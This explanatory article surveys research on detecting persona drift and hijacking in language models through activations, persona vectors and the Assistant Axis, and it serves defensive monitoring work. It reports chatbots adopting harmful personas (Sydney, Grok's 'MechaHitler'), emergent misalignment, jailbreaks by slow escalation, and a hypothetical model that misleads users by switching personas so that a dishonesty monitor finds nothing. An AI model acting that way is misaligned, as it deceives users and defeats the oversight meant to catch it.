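# Tracking Which Persona a Language Model Is Enacting in Long Conversations

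## What is a persona in a language model, and what would it mean for one to be hijacked?

A persona is the character whose words a language model is producing, with that character's traits, knowledge and manner. A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make chatbots out of these models by training them to write the lines of one character, a helpful and polite AI system that researchers call the Assistant. The same model can also write as a pirate, a grieving widow or a hostile computer, and in some conversations it does so even though the company didn't intend it.

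Persona hijacking happens when a user, or text inserted into the conversation, causes another persona to replace the intended one, whether deliberately or by accident. Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant, or another assigned character, over the course of a conversation. Researchers measure drift either in what the model writes or in the numbers it computes while writing, and the two measurements can disagree. They hope the numbers change first, so that a monitor could catch a hijacking before any harmful text appears.

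### Why a text predictor contains characters

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce a reply, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters over a large body of human writing until its predictions fit that writing well. The result is called a base model, and it has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions.

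A language model that gets good at predicting human writing also gets good at simulating the people who write and the people they write about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum.

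Developers make a chatbot from a language model by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and the Assistant and having the model write the Assistant's turns. A short preamble and a few sample exchanges are enough to get a rough chatbot from a base model. In post-training, developers use many such dialogues to adjust the model's parameters so that helpful, accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less probable.

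### The role-play view

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a chatbot is best described as playing a part. The opening text outlines the part, and every later exchange adds to that outline or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the chatbot, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a part quite different from the one its designers intended.

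Shanahan and his co-authors compare a language model to an improviser. They think the more obvious comparison, with an actor who has studied a role, is misleading because nothing commits the model to a single character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. In their view, characters work the same way. The text so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some out. They borrow the word "superposition" for this shrinking set.

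They also argue that there is nobody behind the characters. The simulator, meaning the model plus the procedure that draws tokens from it, has no beliefs or goals, so a user who provokes threats from a chatbot has not uncovered its true self. But a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can still do real damage while playing a character.

Shanahan and colleagues' argument is about base models, and they warned that the line between simulator and character might start to break down after post-training. They also took no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters internally, which a monitor would need it to do.

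### The persona selection model and its rivals

Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the idea to post-trained models. In their account, pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over characters, and post-training acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If developers train the model to answer x with y, characters who would give that answer become more likely and the others less likely. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further.

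The account explains emergent misalignment, in which training a model to slip insecure code into its answers to simple programming requests makes it express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who sneaks vulnerabilities into a client's software is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training makes the model more likely to enact malicious characters. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training prompts, the broad effect goes away, even though the code is the same. That would be hard to explain if the model were only learning coding habits.

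How much of a chatbot's behaviour does the Assistant character explain? Marks and colleagues leave this open, and lay out two extreme pictures.

In one view, the model is a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The model has its own goals, possibly alien ones, and enacts the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In the other view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, something like an operating system or the laws of physics, and only the characters it simulates have goals.

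Some observations count against each extreme. When post-trained models continue text outside the chat format, they mostly behave like base models. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata. A hidden agent with steady goals would presumably show itself more in such text. But post-trained models aren't pure predictors either. In one experiment, models continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability question about dice (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the user was speaking, not the Assistant. Its base model typically gave the two results roughly equal odds. Defenders of the simulation-engine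 view can reply that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters. Marks and his co-authors don't think these observations settle much.

There are also positions in between, and one of them poses a problem for monitoring personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the chatbot misleads its users even though neither character lies. A monitor looking for a dishonest persona would find none, though one that tracked switches between personas might detect the change. If the shoggoth picture is right, monitoring is harder still, because the readings could show an ordinary Assistant until the underlying model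 stops enacting it.

### How researchers look inside

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the latest token can contain some information about the whole conversation.

The list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains the field's working assumption that certain directions in this space correspond to concepts, and that how far a token's vector extends along a direction reflects how salient that concept is at that stage of processing. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) finds the direction for a character trait by taking the difference between the model's activations when it exhibits the trait and when it does not. The most important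 direction for persona drift is the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many played characters to the default Assistant.

The reading is the projection of the activation vector h onto the direction. If v is the direction scaled to length one, the projection is the dot product of v and h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Computing it at every token, or averaging it over each reply, gives a curve that shows how strongly the trait registers as the conversation goes on.

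A probe does a similar job using a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as "villain speaking" and "Assistant speaking", to tell them apart. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about who is speaking, though the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and see whether the output changes. In the toy example, α = 3 turns (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. If adding a direction for flattery makes the model flatter people, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour. A large enough α also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks.

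Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Many of these features are interpretable, but someone still has to work out what each one represents.

Some of the better evidence for the persona selection model comes from sparse autoencoders. Those trained on a base model typically still work on its post-trained version, which suggests that the Assistant draws on concepts the model had already learned from human text. Marks and colleagues point to features that are strongly active on passages where people flatter, keep secrets or speak sarcastically. Adding such a feature to a chat model's activations makes the Assistant do the same. They sensibly caution that features left over from pre-training may be easier for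 researchers to interpret, in which case the evidence makes the theory look better supported than it is.

### Sydney and MechaHitler

Two public episodes show what an unintended persona looks like from the outside. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) describes a two-hour conversation between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft was testing in its Bing search engine in February 2023. At first the chatbot declined improper requests and cited its rules. Then Roose asked whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that stays hidden from the world. The chatbot began to say it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and it listed destructive acts such as hacking websites. Later it gave its name as Sydney, the developers' code name for the project, declared its love for Roose and told him that he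 was unhappy in his marriage. When he tried to change the subject, it kept returning to the theme.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be "provoked" into an unintended tone. Microsoft thought that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. As a remedy, Microsoft announced in a further *The new Bing & Edge* post that it would limit each session to five turns, after which the user had to clear the conversation and start again.

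The other episode took place in July 2025 on X, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to users' posts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that after an update, Grok made a series of antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, a character from the video game Wolfenstein. Neo-Nazi accounts encouraged it. NPR traced the behaviour to a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The line was in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a slightly different explanation from xAI, which blamed outdated instructions that were accidentally active for 16 hours. One of them told Grok to understand the tone and context of a post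 and reflect it in the reply. By this account, Grok then adopted whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

Both companies described a chatbot that matched the text around it, which is roughly what the role-play view would predict. Neither account includes anything about activations. Transcripts can't show whether a distinct character took over inside the model or the model just imitated its surroundings one reply at a time.

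### Three routes to another persona

The quickest way to hijack a persona is with a single prompt that assigns a harmful character, such as a criminal with no scruples. Because the whole attempt comes in one message, a monitor has no earlier turns in which to see a change build up. Many requests for a villain are innocent. The Assistant can write a poisoner's monologue for a novelist and still refuse to explain how to make the poison. The problem begins when the model takes on the character and also stops refusing harmful requests. Beckmann and Butlin draw a related distinction between shallow roles, which the model plays while remaining the Assistant, and deeper changes that replace the Assistant's values.

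A user can hijack a persona by escalating slowly. Each request goes slightly beyond the last, and each reply becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. Marks and colleagues note that once a reply has opened by agreeing to a harmful request, the most likely continuation complies, and many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) exploit this within a single reply. By the same principle, the model's concessions over twenty turns become evidence about which persona is speaking.

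A model's persona can drift without anyone intending it. On some subjects, such as the model's own inner life or a user's despair, a different kind of speaker seems more fitting, and the model's replies shift toward that speaker while both sides carry on in good faith. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls this drift organic and distinguishes it from drift caused by intentional prompting. A filter that scans for attacks won't flag these conversations, which may include some with users who are delusional or thinking of harming themselves.

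Real cases mix the routes. Roose went looking for a hidden side of Bing, but he did not ask it to fall in love with him. The instructions that xAI blamed did not name a character; the character came from the posts in the thread.

### What "believes" can mean

It is tempting to say that a hijacked model believes it is someone else. Shanahan and his co-authors reject that as a literal statement. Marks and his co-authors are happy to discuss the beliefs of the Assistant, in the way one discusses the beliefs of Hamlet, while staying wary of ascribing any to the model underneath. For the purposes of monitoring, the dispute can wait, because the word covers three separate claims that experiments can check without settling whether a model has a mind:

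1. The model's activations carry information about the character it is currently enacting.
2. That information affects what the model writes.
3. Enacting the character changes what the model represents as true.

Projections and probes provide evidence about the first claim, and steering provides evidence about the second. Testing the third requires a truth probe, which is trained to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false.

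Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Activations might reveal the current character only because the transcript makes it obvious, just as they reveal the conversation's language. A monitor that reads them might then add little to reading the text. Or the information about the character might shape every sentence without changing what the model represents as true. For example, when a model playing an eighteenth-century physician prescribes bleeding for a fever, its activations may still mark "bleeding cures fevers" as false, or they may have shifted to fit the physician. Beckmann and Butlin review evidence of both. In one study, the direction for truth followed the persona. In another, convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment altered them more broadly.

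## How can the current persona be read from a model's activations?

Researchers mainly read a persona from activations either by looking for one trait at a time, such as flattery or malice, or by measuring how far the whole character is from the default Assistant. Both methods subtract one average activation from another, and most of the work goes into making sure that the two sets of responses used to compute those averages differ in little besides persona.

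### Persona vectors, one trait at a time

A persona vector is a direction for a single character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a description in ordinary language, and an automated pipeline does the rest:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts. For the trait "impolite", one prompt tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay respectful, even when giving its true opinion.
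2. A language model also writes questions that leave room for the trait without asking for it. For "evil", a question might ask what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. The model under study answers every question under every prompt.
4. A judge, which is another language model, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The pipeline discards responses that don't match their prompt.
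5. The pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each response, averages again over each set of responses, and subtracts.

In symbols, v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait), where h is the average activation over one response. Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subtraction mostly removes information about the topic and leaves whatever differs consistently between the sets.

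*Neural Transparency* (2025) applies these steps to the small model Llama 3.2 3B, using five pairs of prompts and 40 questions to produce 400 responses. The researchers kept responses to trait-encouraging prompts that scored above 50 and responses to trait-discouraging prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required a coherence score of at least 50 from the judge.

The filter matters because a model told to be evil may refuse, and many refusals would distort the average. But filtering the two sets separately can remove the evil answers to some questions while keeping the good answers to the same questions, and then the topics no longer cancel completely. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoided this by keeping a question only when the response meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.

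The procedure gives a separate vector at every layer, and researchers have to choose which to use. No layer works best in every model. *Persona Matters* used a layer about halfway through each model, while *Persona Vectors in Games* used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Steering a model with the "evil" vector made it talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. They also tested whether the vectors could measure a trait, using system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. The projection onto a trait's vector was higher for prompts that led to responses with that trait, even before the model began to answer.

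A persona vector can still pick up traits other than the one it is named after. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the vectors for different traits are not perpendicular and tend to shift together during further training. A rise in the "evil" reading may therefore come partly from a neighbouring trait.

### From 275 roles to a map of characters

Persona vectors only cover traits that somebody thought to look for. Christina Lu and colleagues wanted a map of the characters themselves, and in *The Assistant Axis* they made one for each of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

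They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including gamer, editor, oracle and hive, and had it write five system prompts for each. The model being studied answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, including one about how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 from the default Assistant by asking the same questions under four prompts that told the model to behave normally, and once with no system prompt.

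A judge model then labeled each response as fully in role, partly in role or not in role. A model fully in role doesn't mention being an AI, while one partly in role still identifies as an AI but takes on some of the character's attributes. Lu and colleagues dropped the responses that weren't in role and grouped the full and partial ones separately, so the role of robot could yield both a "fully robot" vector and a "somewhat robot" vector. Each role vector is the average activation over all the response tokens in its group, usually at the model's middle layer. Excluding groups with fewer than ten responses left 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

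Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for structure in the role vectors, treating each vector as a point. This method finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular line along which they are next most spread out, and so on. Each line is called a component and accounts for a share of the points' total spread, or variance.

A few components account for most of the variance among roles. Reaching 70% took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. If the roles had nothing in common, it would have taken hundreds.

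The first component seems to measure how closely a persona resembles a helpful professional. In Llama, the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard are at one end, and the interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at the other.

Because the three models have separate activation spaces, Lu and colleagues could not compare their directions entry by entry. They instead compared where the roles fall along each model's first component. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, so a role near the ghostly end in one model is almost always near the same end in the others.

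They computed these components from the role vectors and then measured where the default Assistant fell on each one. With the range of roles on each component scaled to length 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. This is good evidence that the first component tracks resemblance to the Assistant, because the calculation didn't force the Assistant to be near the end.

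The other components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as the swarm and the hive, to individuals, such as the teenager and the amateur. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles, such as the chef and the bartender, to systematic ones, such as the theorist. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to those of the other two models. Lu and colleagues labeled the components by looking at which roles fell at each end, and they acknowledge that they would need steering experiments to confirm the labels.

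They also repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, using the persona-vector method. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama. The first component again ran from qualities people expect of the Assistant, such as calm and conscientiousness, to qualities developers discourage, such as flippancy and bitterness.

### How much the map leaves out

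The 70% figure describes differences between roles, not the share of a model's activity that concerns personas. Lu and colleagues sampled 18,777 chatbot responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, and found that the components of persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses, most of which a monitor that tracks the persona can ignore. But topic and character are correlated in ordinary text, so some of the variance attributed to persona may also reflect what a response is about.

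The layout of the persona space also depends on which personas are included. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses a very different set, which includes refusal, frustration, national cultures and a habit of writing in capitals. Its first component runs between refusal and frustration, and its third captures style, with emoji at one end and capitals at the other. If a researcher's list has many fantastical creatures and many office jobs, the contrast between those two groups will account for a lot of the variation. I don't think this undermines the finding about the default Assistant's position, but it does make "the main way in which personas differ" too strong a description of the first component.

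A straight axis may also be too simple. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses about 2,000 personas, each answering 40 questions, treats them as lying on a curved surface, and steers along the curve. Lu and colleagues concede that their assumption of a straight direction is "likely flawed". A straight line can still approximate a short stretch of a curve well, but the approximation would get worse as the persona moves further from the responses that the researchers used to draw the line.

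### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues calculate the Assistant Axis by taking the average activation of the default Assistant and subtracting the average of all the role vectors that were fully in role. They use this axis, rather than the first component, for their measurements.

As a toy example, suppose activations have three dimensions, and the average activation is (4, 1, 0) for the default Assistant and (1, 1, 4) for the roles. Subtracting the roles' average from the Assistant's gives (3, 0, −4). This vector has length √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit axis (0.6, 0, −0.8).

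Now suppose the model writes two responses, with average activations of (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Their projections are:

- (3, 2, 1): 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0
- (1, 2, 3): 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8

These projections are hard to interpret without reference points. The Assistant's average projects to 2.4 and the average role to −2.6, so the response at 1.0 is closer to the Assistant and the response at −1.8 is closer to the typical played character. A projection of 0 has no special meaning. The second entry of the axis is 0, so even a large change in a response's second dimension would not affect its projection.

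With a real model, the tokens should come from the model's own reply. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin forced the model's replies to stay near the Assistant end throughout a conversation that would otherwise have pulled them away. The readings on the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that while the model processes a user's message, its position on the axis describes the user. Readers can see live readings in a demonstration that Anthropic set up with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

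The Assistant Axis and the first component are similar but not identical. Their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models, which means the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The match is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

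Anthropic's summary and Beckmann and Butlin also use the name "Assistant Axis" for the first component. The name fits the three models on the map well enough, but it may not fit others. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant wasn't at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the subtraction method, which gives a direction between the Assistant and the roles whether or not that direction has the most spread.

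### Does the same axis come out twice?

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Two independent runs in English gave axes with a similarity of 0.969. Their English axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one, so the smaller sample made almost no difference. They also built a persona vector for "assistant" in the style of Chen and colleagues, using five roles from the far end of the axis as the opposite of the trait. This vector had a similarity of 0.831 to the published axis, so the two methods give much the same direction even though their details differ.

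That agreement holds within English. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and extracted an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise can't account for all of this, because the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity to English of only 0.621 despite having plenty of text on the web.

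These results call for caution because a language model did the translations and no native speaker checked them. The model playing the roles was also less convincing in languages with little web text, where 38% of responses were fully in role, compared with 82% in languages with a lot of it. Still, the Swahili result is hard to dismiss. A developer who extracts an axis from English conversations and uses it to monitor Swahili ones is measuring something rather different from what the axis's label suggests.

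### Steering changes who the model claims to be

To test whether the axis influences what a model writes, Lu and colleagues steered along it and asked the models who they were.

The steering experiment used 50 roles that lie close to the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models usually take on these roles while still identifying as an AI, so steering could change how they identified themselves. Each role had four system prompts and five questions, including "Who are you?", "Where did you come from?" and "Are you role-playing?" A judge model classified the speaker in each response as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice.

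Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger said its name was Qwen and that Tongyi Lab had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

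All three models became more likely to claim another identity as the steering got stronger, but they had different habits:

- Llama was the most likely to drop the Assistant, and it split evenly between human and nonhuman characters.
- Qwen preferred humans and made up birthplaces and careers for them.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred nonhuman characters.

Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical, mystical style whatever role the prompt had assigned, and Qwen sometimes did too. For example, Gemma, in the role of a judge, wrote that it was the gavel and the scale of justice.

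Steering in the other direction made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character. Using the first component instead of the Assistant Axis had similar effects on all three models.

These results show that the axis causally affects the identity a model claims, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. Steering adds the same vector at every token, and strong steering can take the activations well outside the range that any prompt would produce. This may explain the mystical voice, although Lu and colleagues think the voice could reflect what is common to the average played character. The milder steering that produces Alex Carter is the better guide to what a low reading means.

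### The axis is partly older than the Assistant

Post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether it also creates the Assistant Axis.

First, they ran Gemma's in-role responses through the base version of the same model and computed role vectors from its activations. The top three components matched those of the post-trained version at 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and individual role vectors matched at more than 0.99. Such close matches are partly to be expected, since both versions processed exactly the same text. The result shows that the base model already represents the differences between a bard and a consultant when it processes their words, but not that it would write as either of them itself.

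The other test gets closer to that. Lu and colleagues used the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", rather than a question, and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

Steering toward the Assistant made the speaker in the text more likely to be a therapist, a consultant or another supportive professional, and less likely to be a person with a religious or spiritual purpose. Descriptions of the speaker's character mentioned friendliness and kindness more often. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less curious and creative.

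The direction therefore already represented something like "helpful human professional" before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from such characters and picks up other associations later, including the idea of being an AI. This fits the persona selection model. It also suggests why the reading might change without a hijacking. If the axis partly measures how much the speaker sounds like a consultant, an Assistant that writes a poem at a user's request could move along it too.

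### What one axis can't show

A low reading on the Assistant Axis shows that the speaker has moved away from the Assistant, but not who the new speaker is. In the toy example, the responses at (−3, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 3) both project to −1.8, though the two points are far apart. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in real models, where the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon is much more likely to help with a harmful request.

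Role vectors can partly fill this gap. A monitor could compare the activations from a reply with each stored role vector and list the closest matches. Lu and colleagues made this comparison for the default Assistant and found that it was close to the generalist in all three models, and far from the fool, the zealot and the narcissist in Gemma and Llama. Naming an unknown character in the middle of a conversation is harder, because the character may not be on the list. Nobody would have thought to include Sydney in advance, for example, though some of the listed roles might have been close to it.

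The difficulty of reading a persona from activations depends on whether characters form distinct clusters or blend into one another. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona space contains a small number of regions that a model tends to fall into and then stay in. They see evidence for three: the Assistant, a broadly malicious persona that appears in emergent misalignment, and a persona that claims to be conscious. If they are right, a monitor would need to recognise only a handful of dangerous regions. They describe the evidence for a structured persona space as promising but limited, because it came from a single study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Yoo and colleagues have since extracted the axis again, but from the same three models.

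### What trait vectors add

Trait vectors can also describe an unfamiliar persona. A monitor could show that the replies have become more flattering, more intimate and less honest without identifying the persona. This only works if the traits have usable directions in the model's activations, and until recently researchers had tested only a few.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They extracted a persona vector for each trait, steered with it at increasing strengths, and had a judge model score the responses from 0 to 100. They then put each trait into one of three categories:

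- **Natural:** the model already scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70 without steering, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and steering barely helps, or the method can't produce a usable vector at all.

| Group of traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
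|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (plus "evil", with no vector) |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Together, the natural traits describe the Assistant. Both models were resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented by default, and empathetic and trustworthy when they spoke as clinicians. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and 10 as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits and none of the undesirable ones were natural in both models.

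The steerable traits are more useful for detecting a change of persona. They include sycophancy, hallucination, premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-intimate behaviour, several of which would fit a chatbot that has become a user's devoted companion. Because these traits are weak by default and their vectors affect behaviour, a rise in one of them could help identify what kind of character has replaced the Assistant. However, Zeng and colleagues tested the vectors by steering but did not test whether projections onto them track a persona through a conversation.

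The audit is also less informative about the loss of good traits, although a loss of empathy could matter as much as a rise in flattery. Zeng and colleagues only steered toward each trait, and a model that already scores 90 for empathy has little room to improve, so a small gain doesn't show that the vector is useless. Steering away from the trait would have been a better test. The researchers also didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge.

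The audit gives reasons to doubt that a character is simply the sum of its traits. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits came through well, in 67 one trait dominated, and in the other 40 both fell by more than 20 points from the level they reached alone. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable. Reading two traits at once may be more reliable than inducing them. Even so, a monitor's designer shouldn't assume that high scores on two vectors together mean the same as a high score on either one alone.

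The method produced no vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, the only trait for which it failed. The model refused to produce evil responses whenever the word appeared in its system prompt, so there were no activations from such responses to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a publicly available version of the same model trained to comply with harmful requests. When they added that vector to the original model's activations, the model's average evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the best layer. So a developer may need a less safe copy of a model to build a detector for the persona that its safety training most strongly suppresses.

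## When a model plays a character, does it still represent itself as the Assistant?

In the steering experiment from *The Assistant Axis*, Qwen 3 32B played an instructor and described itself as role-playing. When it was steered away from the Assistant, its output described the idea of role-playing as "so close to the truth, yet not quite it".

These answers fit two different accounts of what happens when a model plays a character. In the actor account, the model adds a role but still represents itself as the Assistant. In the replacement account, the new character takes the Assistant's place and has its own view of the world. A transcript can't show which account is correct, because a statement that the model is role-playing might be a learned response, whatever the model's activations contain.

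The actor reading requires only that information tied to the Assistant stay active while the model writes as someone else, and researchers can test for that. Shanahan and colleagues would object to the word "actor" because they think there is nobody behind the characters, but the reading doesn't depend on a hidden self.

### What a janitor shares with the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three kinds of speaker in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. In the Assistant setting, the model replied as itself. In the Roleplay setting, a one-line system prompt had it play Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or a dog named Poppy. In the Story setting, the user asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

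The researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out the differences between speakers. They took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each in 75 ways, covering 25 emotions about the model, the user or a third person. This gave 7,500 samples for the Assistant and 30,000 for the four roleplay personas. Another 5,000 for Story brought the total to 42,500. The model wrote a 50-token response to each.

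They read the features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, looking at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply and at the words "you" and "I". They found 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 active features at the three layers, far too many to interpret, so they removed:

- features that fired only sporadically
- features that fired about equally in every setting
- features between the turns that depended on the exact wording of the prompt, such as any that stopped firing when "You are" became "Respond as"
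- features that had no consistent effect on the output when the researchers steered with them

That left 108, 225 and 196 features. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. They then counted how many features each pair of settings shared:

| Layer | Assistant and Roleplay | Roleplay and Story | Assistant and Story |
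|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

The contrast was sharper in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the roleplay personas but 0, 2 and 4 with story characters.

A few of the features produce Assistant-like behaviour when researchers steer with them. One makes the speaker validate the user's feelings, and it fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every roleplay persona, including the dog. Another, which represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, fired in 11% to 68% of roleplay samples, depending on the persona, and in at most 2.2% of stories.

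Steering with some features at layer 9 also brought the Assistant back after the persona had already spoken in a roleplay. The model began to discuss how it would play the part instead of replying in character.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the experiment's design. The Assistant and Roleplay settings had different system prompts but mostly identical user messages, and in both the model was answering someone with feelings to validate. When the model writes a story, it has no such person to answer. The validation feature might therefore fire for any speaker answering an upset user, whether or not the model still represents that speaker as the Assistant. The Gemma feature is harder to explain this way, because playing a janitor who consoles a customer doesn't require the concept of a Google language model.

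The roleplay personas also become more distinct in deeper layers. All four shared 24 features with the Assistant at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22, by which point each had gained features for its own manner and subject matter. Overall, the model seems to represent the Assistant with a character added on top, at least for four simple personas and very short replies.

### Immersive Simulation Mode

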